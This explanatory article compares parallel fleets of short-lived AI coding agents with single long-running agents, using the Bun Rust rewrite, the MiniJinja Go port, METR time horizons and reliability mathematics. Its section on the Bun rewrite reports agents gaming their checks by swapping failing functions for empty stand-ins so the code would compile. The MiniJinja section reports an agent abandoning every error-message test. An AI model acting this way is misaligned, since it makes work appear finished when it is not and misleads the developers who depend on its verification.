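# Parallel fleets of short-lived AI agents versus single long-running agents

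## Fleets of short-lived agents and single long-running agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out with a tool such as a text editor, test runner or web browser, and the model reads the result. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. People now give agents jobs that would take a person weeks, and there are two broad ways to set up a job of that size. One agent can keep the whole task and run for many hours or days, or a fleet of agents can share it, each starting fresh on one small piece and ending when that piece is done. Most evidence comparing the two comes from software development, where programmers have tried both.

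### One kind of job, done both ways

Moving a program from one programming language to another is a convenient example because developers have done it both with fleets of short-lived agents and with single long-running agents, and have published the details.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a fleet of agents to translate Bun, his widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into the language Rust. The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The agents took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, provides an outside check on part of this account. He searched the copy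 of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and found signs of the then-unreleased Rust version of Bun in it.

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how patterns in Zig code should carry over into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a file called PORTING.md. More agents then worked out how long each piece of data in the program has to stay in memory and put the answers in a second file. Files like these are handoffs, meaning text that one agent leaves for another agent or for a person. The agents that translated the code started with the two files and knew nothing of Sumner's conversation with Claude.

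In the main phase, each subtask was one Zig file. An agent worked with the original file, the two guides and its own reasoning in its context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Its part ended once it had written the Rust version. Two more agents then reviewed the result and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner says these reviewers saw only the changed lines and none of the first agent's reasoning, although in his trial run they also compared each file with the Zig original and the guides. A fourth agent applied the corrections. The harness, which is the ordinary software that starts the agents, gives them tools and stores their work, was Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran this loop in four separate copies of the project with 16 agents in each, or about 64 at once.

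The first full-scale attempt lasted about two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the project. One ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then a command wiped them. Sumner banned those commands and split the work across the four copies. The translation itself then took around two days, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a retelling of the project in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

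None of it worked yet. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became the next subtasks, followed by failing tests. A verifier is a test, program, agent or person that decides whether a piece of work is correct, and the Bun rewrite used all four. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which contains over a million individual checks. It is written in a third language, so it could test the new program exactly as it had tested the old one. Verifiers need checking too. When told to make everything compile, agents began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled, and Sumner had to give the reviewers a new rule. He merged the new version when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Nineteen known faults still got through, and all have since been repaired. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

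One example of the single-agent form is the porting of MiniJinja, a much smaller program that fills text templates with data. *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent* describes how the program's creator used one agent to move it from Rust to the language Go in one session. The session ran for about ten hours, three supervised and seven unattended overnight. He gave 34 prompts and about 45 minutes of attention, and paid $60. The verifier was again a set of existing tests, which compare the program's output with stored correct answers.

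This agent first discussed how to check the port, then built the tools for checking it, then worked through the program from the part that reads a template to the part that executes one. At one point it gave up on every test of an error message because Go could not reproduce the exact wording, and the developer told it to accept near matches. The same agent then carried on with the work, whereas in a fleet somebody would have had to write that correction into a file for later agents.

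A session that long is hard to fit in the context window. Models measure text in tokens, roughly fragments of words, and in March 2026 Willison put the usual limit at around a million tokens, with benchmarks often showing better results below 200,000. When the window is full, as *Building an internal agent* explains, an agent has to give up or compact its record, replacing it with a summary so that work can continue. The MiniJinja agent went through compaction during the night, and before going to bed the developer had also switched models, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex. The continuity of the record made this a single agent, and even the record was partly a summary. An agent working from a summary of its own past is not so different from a new worker reading somebody else's notes. The two forms differ in how much of the past is kept and who decides what to keep,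 and there are cases in between.

The difference between $165,000 for Bun and $60 for MiniJinja doesn't show how the number of agents affects cost, because the programs differ enormously in size and the ports used different models. Nobody ported Bun with one agent or MiniJinja with 64.

### Run length, number of agents and duration of the goal

People use "long-running" to describe how long one agent runs, how many agents run at once, or how long somebody or something keeps pursuing a goal. These three can vary independently.

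The Bun rewrite took 11 days and ran dozens of agents at once, but each agent handled only a file, a batch of errors or a failing test and then finished. With MiniJinja, the agent ran for as long as the main push towards the goal. The same is true of a test in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, where the company's coding agent ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours and wrote some 30,000 lines of code for a design tool from scratch.

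A long goal can also be pursued without many simultaneous agents or a single long-running one. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent takes the next item from a task list, makes the change, runs the tests and saves the work. The harness then clears its context and starts again with the following item. Only one agent runs at a time and none runs for long, but the loop can continue all night. Its memory is in files: the history of saved changes, a progress log, the task list, and a page of lessons from earlier rounds. Willison, by contrast, ran six agents at once in November 2025, none of which had a long goal. They ran in separate windows with the same instructions, and each updated a different small add-on to his database software.

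A project can therefore last for weeks although no agent in it lasts more than a few hours. Vendors obscure this when they call the agents long-running. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that the difficulty with what it calls long-running agents is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, reports that Claude worked for several days on a program that models light from the early universe. He had Claude keep a log of its progress, and stresses that such a log should include failed approaches so that later sessions don't try them again. The work could be described as one agent running for several days or as a series of agents with good notes, depending on how much weight one gives the log.

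A fourth quantity, the "time horizon", measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes time horizons for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Opus 4.5 also began the MiniJinja port, but the ten hours of that session cannot be compared with the model's horizon, because the session was measured in clock time and the horizon in human labour.

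METR's definition of a long task also excludes work that is long only because it combines many separate tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because they could easily be divided among many people. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A fleet can therefore complete a year of human work without showing that its model has a time horizon anywhere near a year. Bun probably falls between these two examples. Its files were easy to divide among agents, but they eventually had to work together. When parts of the new program turned out to have circular dependencies, Sumner needed a plan for the whole codebase before the agents could go back to fixing errors one at a time.

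### From one assistant to fleets

According to Osmani, most developers in the autumn of 2025 still worked with one coding assistant, typing a request, waiting, reading the answer and replying. Services such as OpenAI's Codex Cloud and Google's Jules instead run agents in the background. A developer assigns a task, and an agent works on it on a remote machine and later returns a proposed change.

Once an agent no longer needs watching, a developer may want to start a second one. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, says he was sceptical at first, because somebody has to review what the agents write and he could hardly keep up with one. Within a few weeks he was running several. He still thought the code needed review, and he could still focus on only one significant change at a time, but he had found side jobs that take little effort to check: throwaway prototypes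 to see whether two pieces of software work together, explanations of how old code behaves, and small repairs such as clearing a warning message. He also gave agents larger changes that he had specified in detail beforehand, since it takes much less effort to check code against a plan one wrote oneself.

All of this still involved only a handful of agents on separate tasks. Fleets working on a single project came in 2026. In January, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reported that hundreds of agents had worked together on a web browser. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model trained to divide up tasks, and said it could direct up to 100 subagents. Anthropic followed in February with a team of parallel Claudes that built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions, by Mishra-Sharma's count. When OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex in mid-March,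 Willison noted that coding agents now widely supported the pattern. The Bun rewrite came two months later.

Single-agent runs were also getting longer in these months, so fleets did not replace them. OpenAI reports that its engineers regularly see a single Codex run work on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep, and the 25-hour run used a model released only in February 2026. Developers were improving both approaches at once, sometimes within the same company, which is one reason the evidence does not settle which approach long tasks need.

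### What depends on the answer

Suppose customers will pay for finished work that takes days or weeks. If only an agent that can pursue a goal for days can supply it, demand pushes developers to build such agents. Much writing on AI safety is about roughly this kind of system, which pursues an objective over long stretches with little supervision. If a harness can get the same output from agents that each do a bounded piece well and then stop, developers have less reason to build long-running agents, and buyers reward competence at the individual pieces.

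There are three views on this. The first is that work of any length can be split among short-lived agents, given clear subtasks, good handoffs and a reliable verifier. Osmani's advice to programmers is close to this view. The second is that one continuous agent does better, at least where the parts depend closely on one another. Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent working in sequence might suit his physics program for this reason, since a small early error there shifts everything after it. The third is that a fleet still needs a long-held goal, but moves it into a planning agent, a set of files, a test suite or a person. In the Bun rewrite, part of the goal was in the two guides and the tests, and part was held by Sumner, who spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the loops when they went wrong.

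## The case for splitting long work among short-lived agents

Four arguments support the view that short-lived agents can do work of any length: an agent works better with little in its context, checks between subtasks stop errors from spreading, cheap models can do most of the pieces, and many agents finish sooner than one. The argument about errors is the strongest, but checks between subtasks are also the easiest of these advantages to give a single long-running agent.

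### Smaller contexts

*Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin at Cursor, describes a large task as a tree. The goal is the root, and it divides into smaller and smaller parts until each leaf is a piece of work that an agent can do directly. A lone agent has to do the work at every leaf itself. While it repairs one function, it also has to keep in its context where that function belongs, what remains to be done and what the whole program is for. Lin thinks this is why long-running agents drift, either losing the goal while they concentrate on a piece or doing the piece badly while they hold on to the goal.

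Cursor's fleets use two kinds of agent. A planner splits the goal into subtasks, and each worker carries out one. The planner never writes code, so low-level detail doesn't fill its context, and the workers never plan. Lin suspects that dividing context this way, more than running agents in parallel, lets the fleets take on larger jobs. If he is right, splitting work should help even when only one agent runs at a time, as in the overnight loop that Osmani describes.

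Lin presents this as a suspicion, and his experiment can't show that a lone agent would have drifted. It compared an older fleet with a newer one, both building a database program. Cursor also ran two models alone on the job but graded those runs only informally.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a model's own record can harm its work. In its experiment, models had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only execution. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made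 no mistakes.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because a language model tends to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, which after many wrong answers may well be another wrong answer. Very large models almost eliminated the harm from length over 100 turns, but they still made more errors when their histories contained errors.

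A fresh agent has no errors of its own to imitate, and self-conditioning shrank when Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the history. But their results for thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, weaken this argument. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all the earlier answers were wrong or all were right. Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. The experiment used mid-2025 models and an artificial task, so it is a poor guide to how much self-conditioning remains in agents that write software today.

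Errors still tend to follow one another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first wrong step. In the software and computer-use runs, where they had labels for every step, the step after a wrong one was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This ratio mixes several causes, so it can't be attributed to self-conditioning alone. Errors also cluster where a task is hard, and a wrong step changes the files as well as the record, so a new agent with a clean context can still inherit a broken file.

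Irrelevant text in a model's context can harm its work even when the context contains no errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs. When Serval added a block of irrelevant text before every record, it made errors in all 20. A list of the codes already seen, which the model needed for another part of the task, damaged the numbering even more. A harness that gives each worker everything that might be useful could therefore lose much of the benefit of splitting the work.

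Crowded contexts may not explain all drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered, and these collapses did not clearly correlate with the context window filling up.

### What cutting a task does to its chance of success

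If an agent gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would therefore succeed at a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For s of one half, this gives 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

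Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to METR's time horizons, counting minutes of human work instead of steps. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute (a constant hazard rate). If T is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/T, and T is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks, about a third as long as T for an 80% chance of success and about a seventieth as long for 99%.

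In Ord's model, splitting a task does not by itself change its chance of success. A one-hour task is as likely to succeed as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. The same is true of the 1,000 steps. With 20 subtasks of 50 steps, each subtask has a 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, chance of success, and the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.951²⁰, again 37%.

This depends on the risk staying constant, and researchers disagree about whether it does. METR's own data already fitted Ord's constant-risk model only loosely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, while the model predicts a third. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter that lets the risk rise or fall during a task. A value of 1 means constant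 risk, and a lower value means the risk falls. AI models clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was 0.37.

Falling risk would make fleets less reliable, because each new agent would start in the early period, when failure is most likely. For example, suppose one agent completes a task half the time, and the task is instead divided equally among 20 agents, with no checks. If the parameter is 0.6 and every agent starts at the beginning of the curve, the chance of success falls from 50% to about 10%.

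The case for falling risk is in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with constant risk, can produce exactly the same curve, because the long tasks that agents finish would tend to be the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. In Zhao's model, if risk within a task is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one task about as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. For leading models, the task with the matching success rate was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that risk rises during a task. This interpretation depends on several assumptions that Zhao could not verify. The evidence is also weaker in the newer of METR's two data releases, where none of the ten leading models clearly shows the pattern when the analysis includes only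 tasks that METR timed people doing.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model in which the chance of error at each step grows in proportion to the number of steps before it. Each new agent would then start at the lowest error rate, so splitting the work would help even without checks. Since it is unsettled whether the error rate rises or falls as an agent works, a constant rate is a reasonable middle assumption.

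### What checking adds

The 20 subtasks are more useful when a verifier checks each one. Suppose first that the verifier is perfect and each subtask gets up to three attempts. A subtask fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.049³ of the time, or about once in 8,600. All 20 then succeed 99.8% of the time.

Suppose the verifier catches only 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and allows unlimited retries. Each attempt is correct 95.1% of the time, wrong but accepted about 1% of the time, and otherwise retried. An accepted piece is therefore correct with probability 0.951/(0.951 + 0.0098), or 99.0%, and all 20 pieces are correct about 82% of the time.

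| Arrangement of the 1,000 steps | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|
| One run, no check | 37% |
| 20 subtasks, no checks | 37% |
| One run with a perfect check at the end, up to three attempts | 75% |
| 20 subtasks, a perfect check after each, up to three attempts | 99.8% |
| 20 subtasks, each check catches 80% of failures, unlimited retries | 82% |
| 20 subtasks, each check catches a third of failures, unlimited retries | 51% |

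Early checks also save work. If a perfect verifier checked only the finished run, an agent would need 2.7 complete runs on average to produce a good one, or about 2,720 steps. If the verifier checked after every 50 steps, the average would fall to about 1,050 steps.

One of two generous assumptions is that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, some subtasks are hard for a model every time. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated runs in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retries can therefore help when an agent fails by chance, but they help much less often when it lacks the ability to do the subtask.

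The other is the quality of the verifier. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run. The best of them found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. These figures can't be used directly in the table, because finding the exact step is harder than judging whether a finished piece works. But the models were biased on the easier question too, either flagging good runs or missing bad ones. The agents also often missed their own mistakes, though the software agents were comparatively good at recovering because error messages and other feedback from the computer revealed them. That favours jobs like the Bun rewrite, which had a compiler and existing tests, over jobs where the only verifier is another model.

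Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier model, Scout, that located mistakes better than the leading models did. When Scout chose the best of several complete runs, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench. Several imperfect verifiers can also catch more failures together than any one of them alone, provided they miss different things. If two verifiers each catch 80% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, and the 82% in the table also rises to 96%. Cursor tries to make its reviewing agents miss different things by giving them different material, models and personalities, and Lin suspects that the layers of review did much to keep quality up.

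This arithmetic doesn't depend on how many agents do the work. One long-running agent could stop every 50 steps, run the same tests and return to its last good copy after a failure, and its chance of success would be the same. The agent that ported MiniJinja worked somewhat like this, testing against stored answers as it went.

Serval's ledger is a small example of a checkpoint working well within one continuous run. Around the hundredth record, Serval changed the number in the model's own history by ten. Without help, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When he put the true number before each new record, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20. A single agent can therefore recover if an outside source keeps an accurate account of where the work stands. The source here was always right, and keeping such an account for a real project is much harder.

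Beyond what checkpoints provide, a fleet offers a second attempt by an agent that hasn't seen the first, and a reviewer that didn't write the work. These advantages are real but modest. A harness can also clear a single agent's record before a retry, which leaves little difference between that agent and a new one.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme demonstration of splitting so far, a system called MAKER built to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ - 1). Leading models attempting the puzzle in one go had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

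MAKER has each agent choose one move. The agent receives the rules, a general strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, and then its work is over. The harness puts the same question to at least three agents in parallel. It discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that rambling and malformed answers were signs of a confused model. It then counts identical answers as votes and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. The harness passes the winning position to the agents choosing the next move.

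To see how reliable the vote is, suppose each agent is right with probability p and all the wrong ones give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The two sequences differ only in that the first has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so the first is (p/(1-p))ᵏ times as likely. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of winning and losing. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1-p)/p)ᵏ). All s steps have to go right, which gives

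success = (1 + ((1-p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If agents are right 99% of the time and a puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 34% with a voting margin of k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. The difference is this large because each extra vote of margin divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99. The margin needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more voting per move.

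The run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even then, with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand. A margin of three was enough for MAKER to solve the puzzle without a mistake. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In an earlier trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never made an error on the same move. But a few moves were hard for no clear reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

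Splitting the work makes this voting possible. If each agent made 100 moves, two answers would match only if all 100 moves agreed. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, majority voting on the combined result of many steps helped only marginally.

The obvious objection is that somebody had already done the hard part. The agents were given the strategy, the puzzle divides into moves of equal size, and a single line can describe everything the next agent needs to know. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is finding a plan, from execution, which is following it, and say they tested only execution. Software projects don't begin with a correct list of every small step, and working out that list is a large part of the project. Meyerson and colleagues have begun letting agents propose ways of dividing a problem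 and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but the steps of multiplication are also already well known. MAKER is good evidence that length alone need not defeat unreliable agents, though it has little bearing on work that nobody yet knows how to divide.

### Cheap models for most of the work

According to Lin, a large task needs the most capable models at only a few moments, including the first division of the work, the main design decisions and some of the trade-offs. Once a strong planner has settled these and written explicit instructions, a cheaper worker only has to follow them. A lone agent would usually use the same model throughout, which means paying the highest price for the routine parts too.

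If workers handle 90% of the tokens and their model costs a tenth as much per token as the planner's, the total cost is 19% of what it would be using the planner's model for everything. Planning accounts for over half of that cost, so making the workers even cheaper would save little. In most of Cursor's runs, workers handled at least 90% of the tokens.

Short contexts also save money, because a model processes its accumulated context again at every step and providers charge for those tokens. If each step adds 500 tokens, a single agent processes about 250 million tokens over 1,000 steps. Twenty agents working 50 steps each process about 13 million in total, plus their handoffs. Discounts for repeated text and compaction both narrow the difference.

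The model with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest for the job. Among the OpenAI models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost once they counted the votes each model would need. Weak workers are also more dangerous when the verifier is imperfect. In the earlier example, where the verifier catches 80% of failures, raising the workers' error rate from one to two per thousand steps lowers the chance of overall success from 82% to 66%. Some of the money saved on workers may therefore have to go to checking.

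### Speed and the longest chain

Many agents working at the same time can finish a project sooner, and for some customers speed matters more than cost. A project with W hours of agent work takes N agents at least W/N hours, even if they divide it perfectly. It also takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, where each step must wait for the previous one to finish, and adding agents doesn't shorten that chain.

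If the 20 subtasks of 50 steps are independent, 20 agents can finish them in the time one agent takes to do 50 steps. If each subtask needs the result of the one before, 20 agents take as long as one. If the longest chain of dependent subtasks has four in it, the project takes at least as long as 200 steps, so a fleet of any size can be at most five times faster than a single agent.

Retries reduce the gain a little further, because a project can't finish until its slowest part does. Even with 20 independent subtasks and a perfect verifier, there is a 63% chance that at least one subtask fails its first check and the project has to wait for a second round.

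MAKER is an extreme case of a project whose work must be done almost entirely in sequence. Agents can vote on a move at the same time, but each move starts from the position the last one left, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of moves. At one second a move, the 20-disk puzzle would take 12 days with any number of agents. The translation stage of the Bun rewrite was close to the opposite extreme, with dozens of agents working on separate files.

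## The case for one agent that keeps the whole task

Supporters of a single agent doubt that a planner splitting work among short-lived agents can tell each worker what it needs to know. Much of what an agent learns and decides during a long task never gets into the instructions, so a worker that sees only those instructions can do its piece well and still produce something that doesn't fit the rest.

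### Decisions nobody wrote down

The best-known statement of this view is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. It describes a fleet building a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. A planner asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird the player can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine the two.

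Yan thinks that copying the user's request into every worker's context isn't enough to fix this. The request has usually developed over several turns of conversation, and the planner may have read files and run commands before deciding how to divide the work. Any of those details could change what a subtask means. He therefore recommends that agents share their full records, including every action and result.

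In Yan's second version of the example, the workers have that shared record and understand their subtasks. The bird and the background can still end up in completely different visual styles, because the instructions don't specify a style and each worker has to choose one without seeing what the other is doing. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". Whenever an agent writes code, it settles small questions about style, structure and unusual inputs, and two agents working apart can settle them differently. Sharing records beforehand can't prevent this, because the agents haven't made those decisions yet.

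Yan's default is a single agent that takes one action at a time and keeps everything it has done so far in its context. It can still use subagents to answer questions, as Claude Code did in June 2025 by his account. Those subagents investigated the code but usually didn't write any, and the main agent never worked in parallel with them. The main agent got their answers without filling its context with the search.

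The post contains no measurements, and the Flappy Bird project is imaginary. Yan's most concrete evidence comes from the coding tools of 2024, in which a large model often described a change in words and a small model rewrote the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, tools more often had one model do both. Even this short handoff evidently lost information, although a stronger model might have understood the same descriptions.

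The strength of this argument depends on how many decisions a project can make in advance. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner's two guides specified how to translate recurring patterns, and the existing Zig program defined nearly all of the new one's behavior. A team designing a new product has no original to copy, and makes many of its decisions only when it reaches the code that needs them.

### How much a message can lose

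Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the point about lost context into mathematical form. Let Y be the correct answer to a problem, and C the full context of a single agent, including its reasoning so far. In a multi-agent system, an agent receives a message M that another agent or process has made from C. They write this as M = g(C), where g is whatever turns the context into the message, possibly with some randomness. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

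I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

A message M can't contain more information about the answer than the context C it came from. An agent with C could write M itself and use it as the receiver would, so it would be right just as often, and it may also have a better method available. The lowest error rate achievable with C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable with M.

For example, suppose the gap between the pipes can have one of eight equally likely widths, and the bird has to match it. The planner's context contains the width, which is three bits. If its message only asks for a bird that moves up and down, the worker can guess the width correctly one time in eight. If the message adds that the gap is one of the four narrowest, it contains one bit, and the worker can guess correctly one time in four. If the message states the width, it contains all three bits, and the two sides of the inequality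 are equal. MAKER's handoffs in the Towers of Hanoi were close to this last case.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish that handoffs lose anything important. It also assumes that the single agent has C and uses it without degradation. Tran and Kiela allow for models that use a long context badly and so, in effect, work from a damaged copy of C. The inequality doesn't show whether that copy or a well-chosen message is more useful. The theorem also doesn't account for what a worker finds out for itself. For example, a worker can run a test and learn something that was in neither the message nor the planner's context.

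Tran and Kiela tested the idea on two collections of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose answers require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Multi-agent systems often do better simply because they use more computation, so they gave every arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both collections.

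| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

In the sequence, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. In the debate, two agents each answered the whole question and criticised each other's answers, then a third agent gave the final answer. A limit of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. At every limit from 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though many of the differences for individual models were within the margin of error.

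With 10,000 tokens, debate and two other arrangements that gave every agent the whole question scored within a point of the single agent. The two arrangements that divided the question stayed roughly three to four points behind. Dividing the question seems to have reduced accuracy more than adding agents did.

Some of the sequence's mistakes seem to come from information lost in handoffs between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent was right and the sequence wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also lost a correct answer this way in 9 of the 72, so handoffs can't explain all such losses.

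Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequence of agents did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, though the single agent stayed ahead throughout. An agent's working record is more likely to contain irrelevant material than random words, so this result slightly favours the single agent. However, the tasks were far smaller than a project that lasts for days, and the agents had no tools. The experiment is fair evidence that dividing a short problem reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show whether one agent can make good use of several days of its own history.

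### Several advisers and one writer

Cognition itself has since found that a full record can be a handicap. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes an agent that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Even when Devin wrote the changes, the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Yan says the reviewer works best when it starts with none of Devin's context.

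Yan gives two reasons. A reviewer without the instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it may question something that Devin accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure design. The reviewer also starts with only the changed lines, so it avoids "context rot", the harm that a long record does to a model's decisions. Yan gives no bug count for a reviewer that had the full record, and no rate of false alarms, so his figures don't separate the benefit of the clean context from the benefit of looking twice.

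The finding is compatible with Tran and Kiela's argument. A worker gets M in place of C when a planner delegates to it, but Devin still has C when it receives a reviewer's report. It needs that wider context to judge which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Yan says that without this filtering, the agents can loop, disobey the user or do work that nobody requested.

By April 2026, Cognition's rule was that several agents may advise but only one should write. In another version, a cheap model does the work and can consult a more capable one. Cognition tried this with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, as the writer and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser. SWE-1.5 was too weak for this to work well, because it couldn't determine when to consult the adviser or what question to send. The approach worked better with leading models from different companies that had different strengths. Cognition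 found it best to send the adviser a copy of the writer's whole context, as Yan had recommended for workers in 2025.

For larger jobs, such as a week of work or a feature spread over ten pull requests, Cognition now lets one Devin act as a manager that splits the job, starts child Devins on the pieces and combines their results. This stretches the single-writer rule, and most of the problems Yan reports are ones he had predicted. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and treated child agents as if they had information they had never been given. Child agents didn't pass on discoveries that other children needed unless Cognition had specifically arranged for that. Yan says that each problem took dedicated work to address and that Cognition is still improving on all of them.

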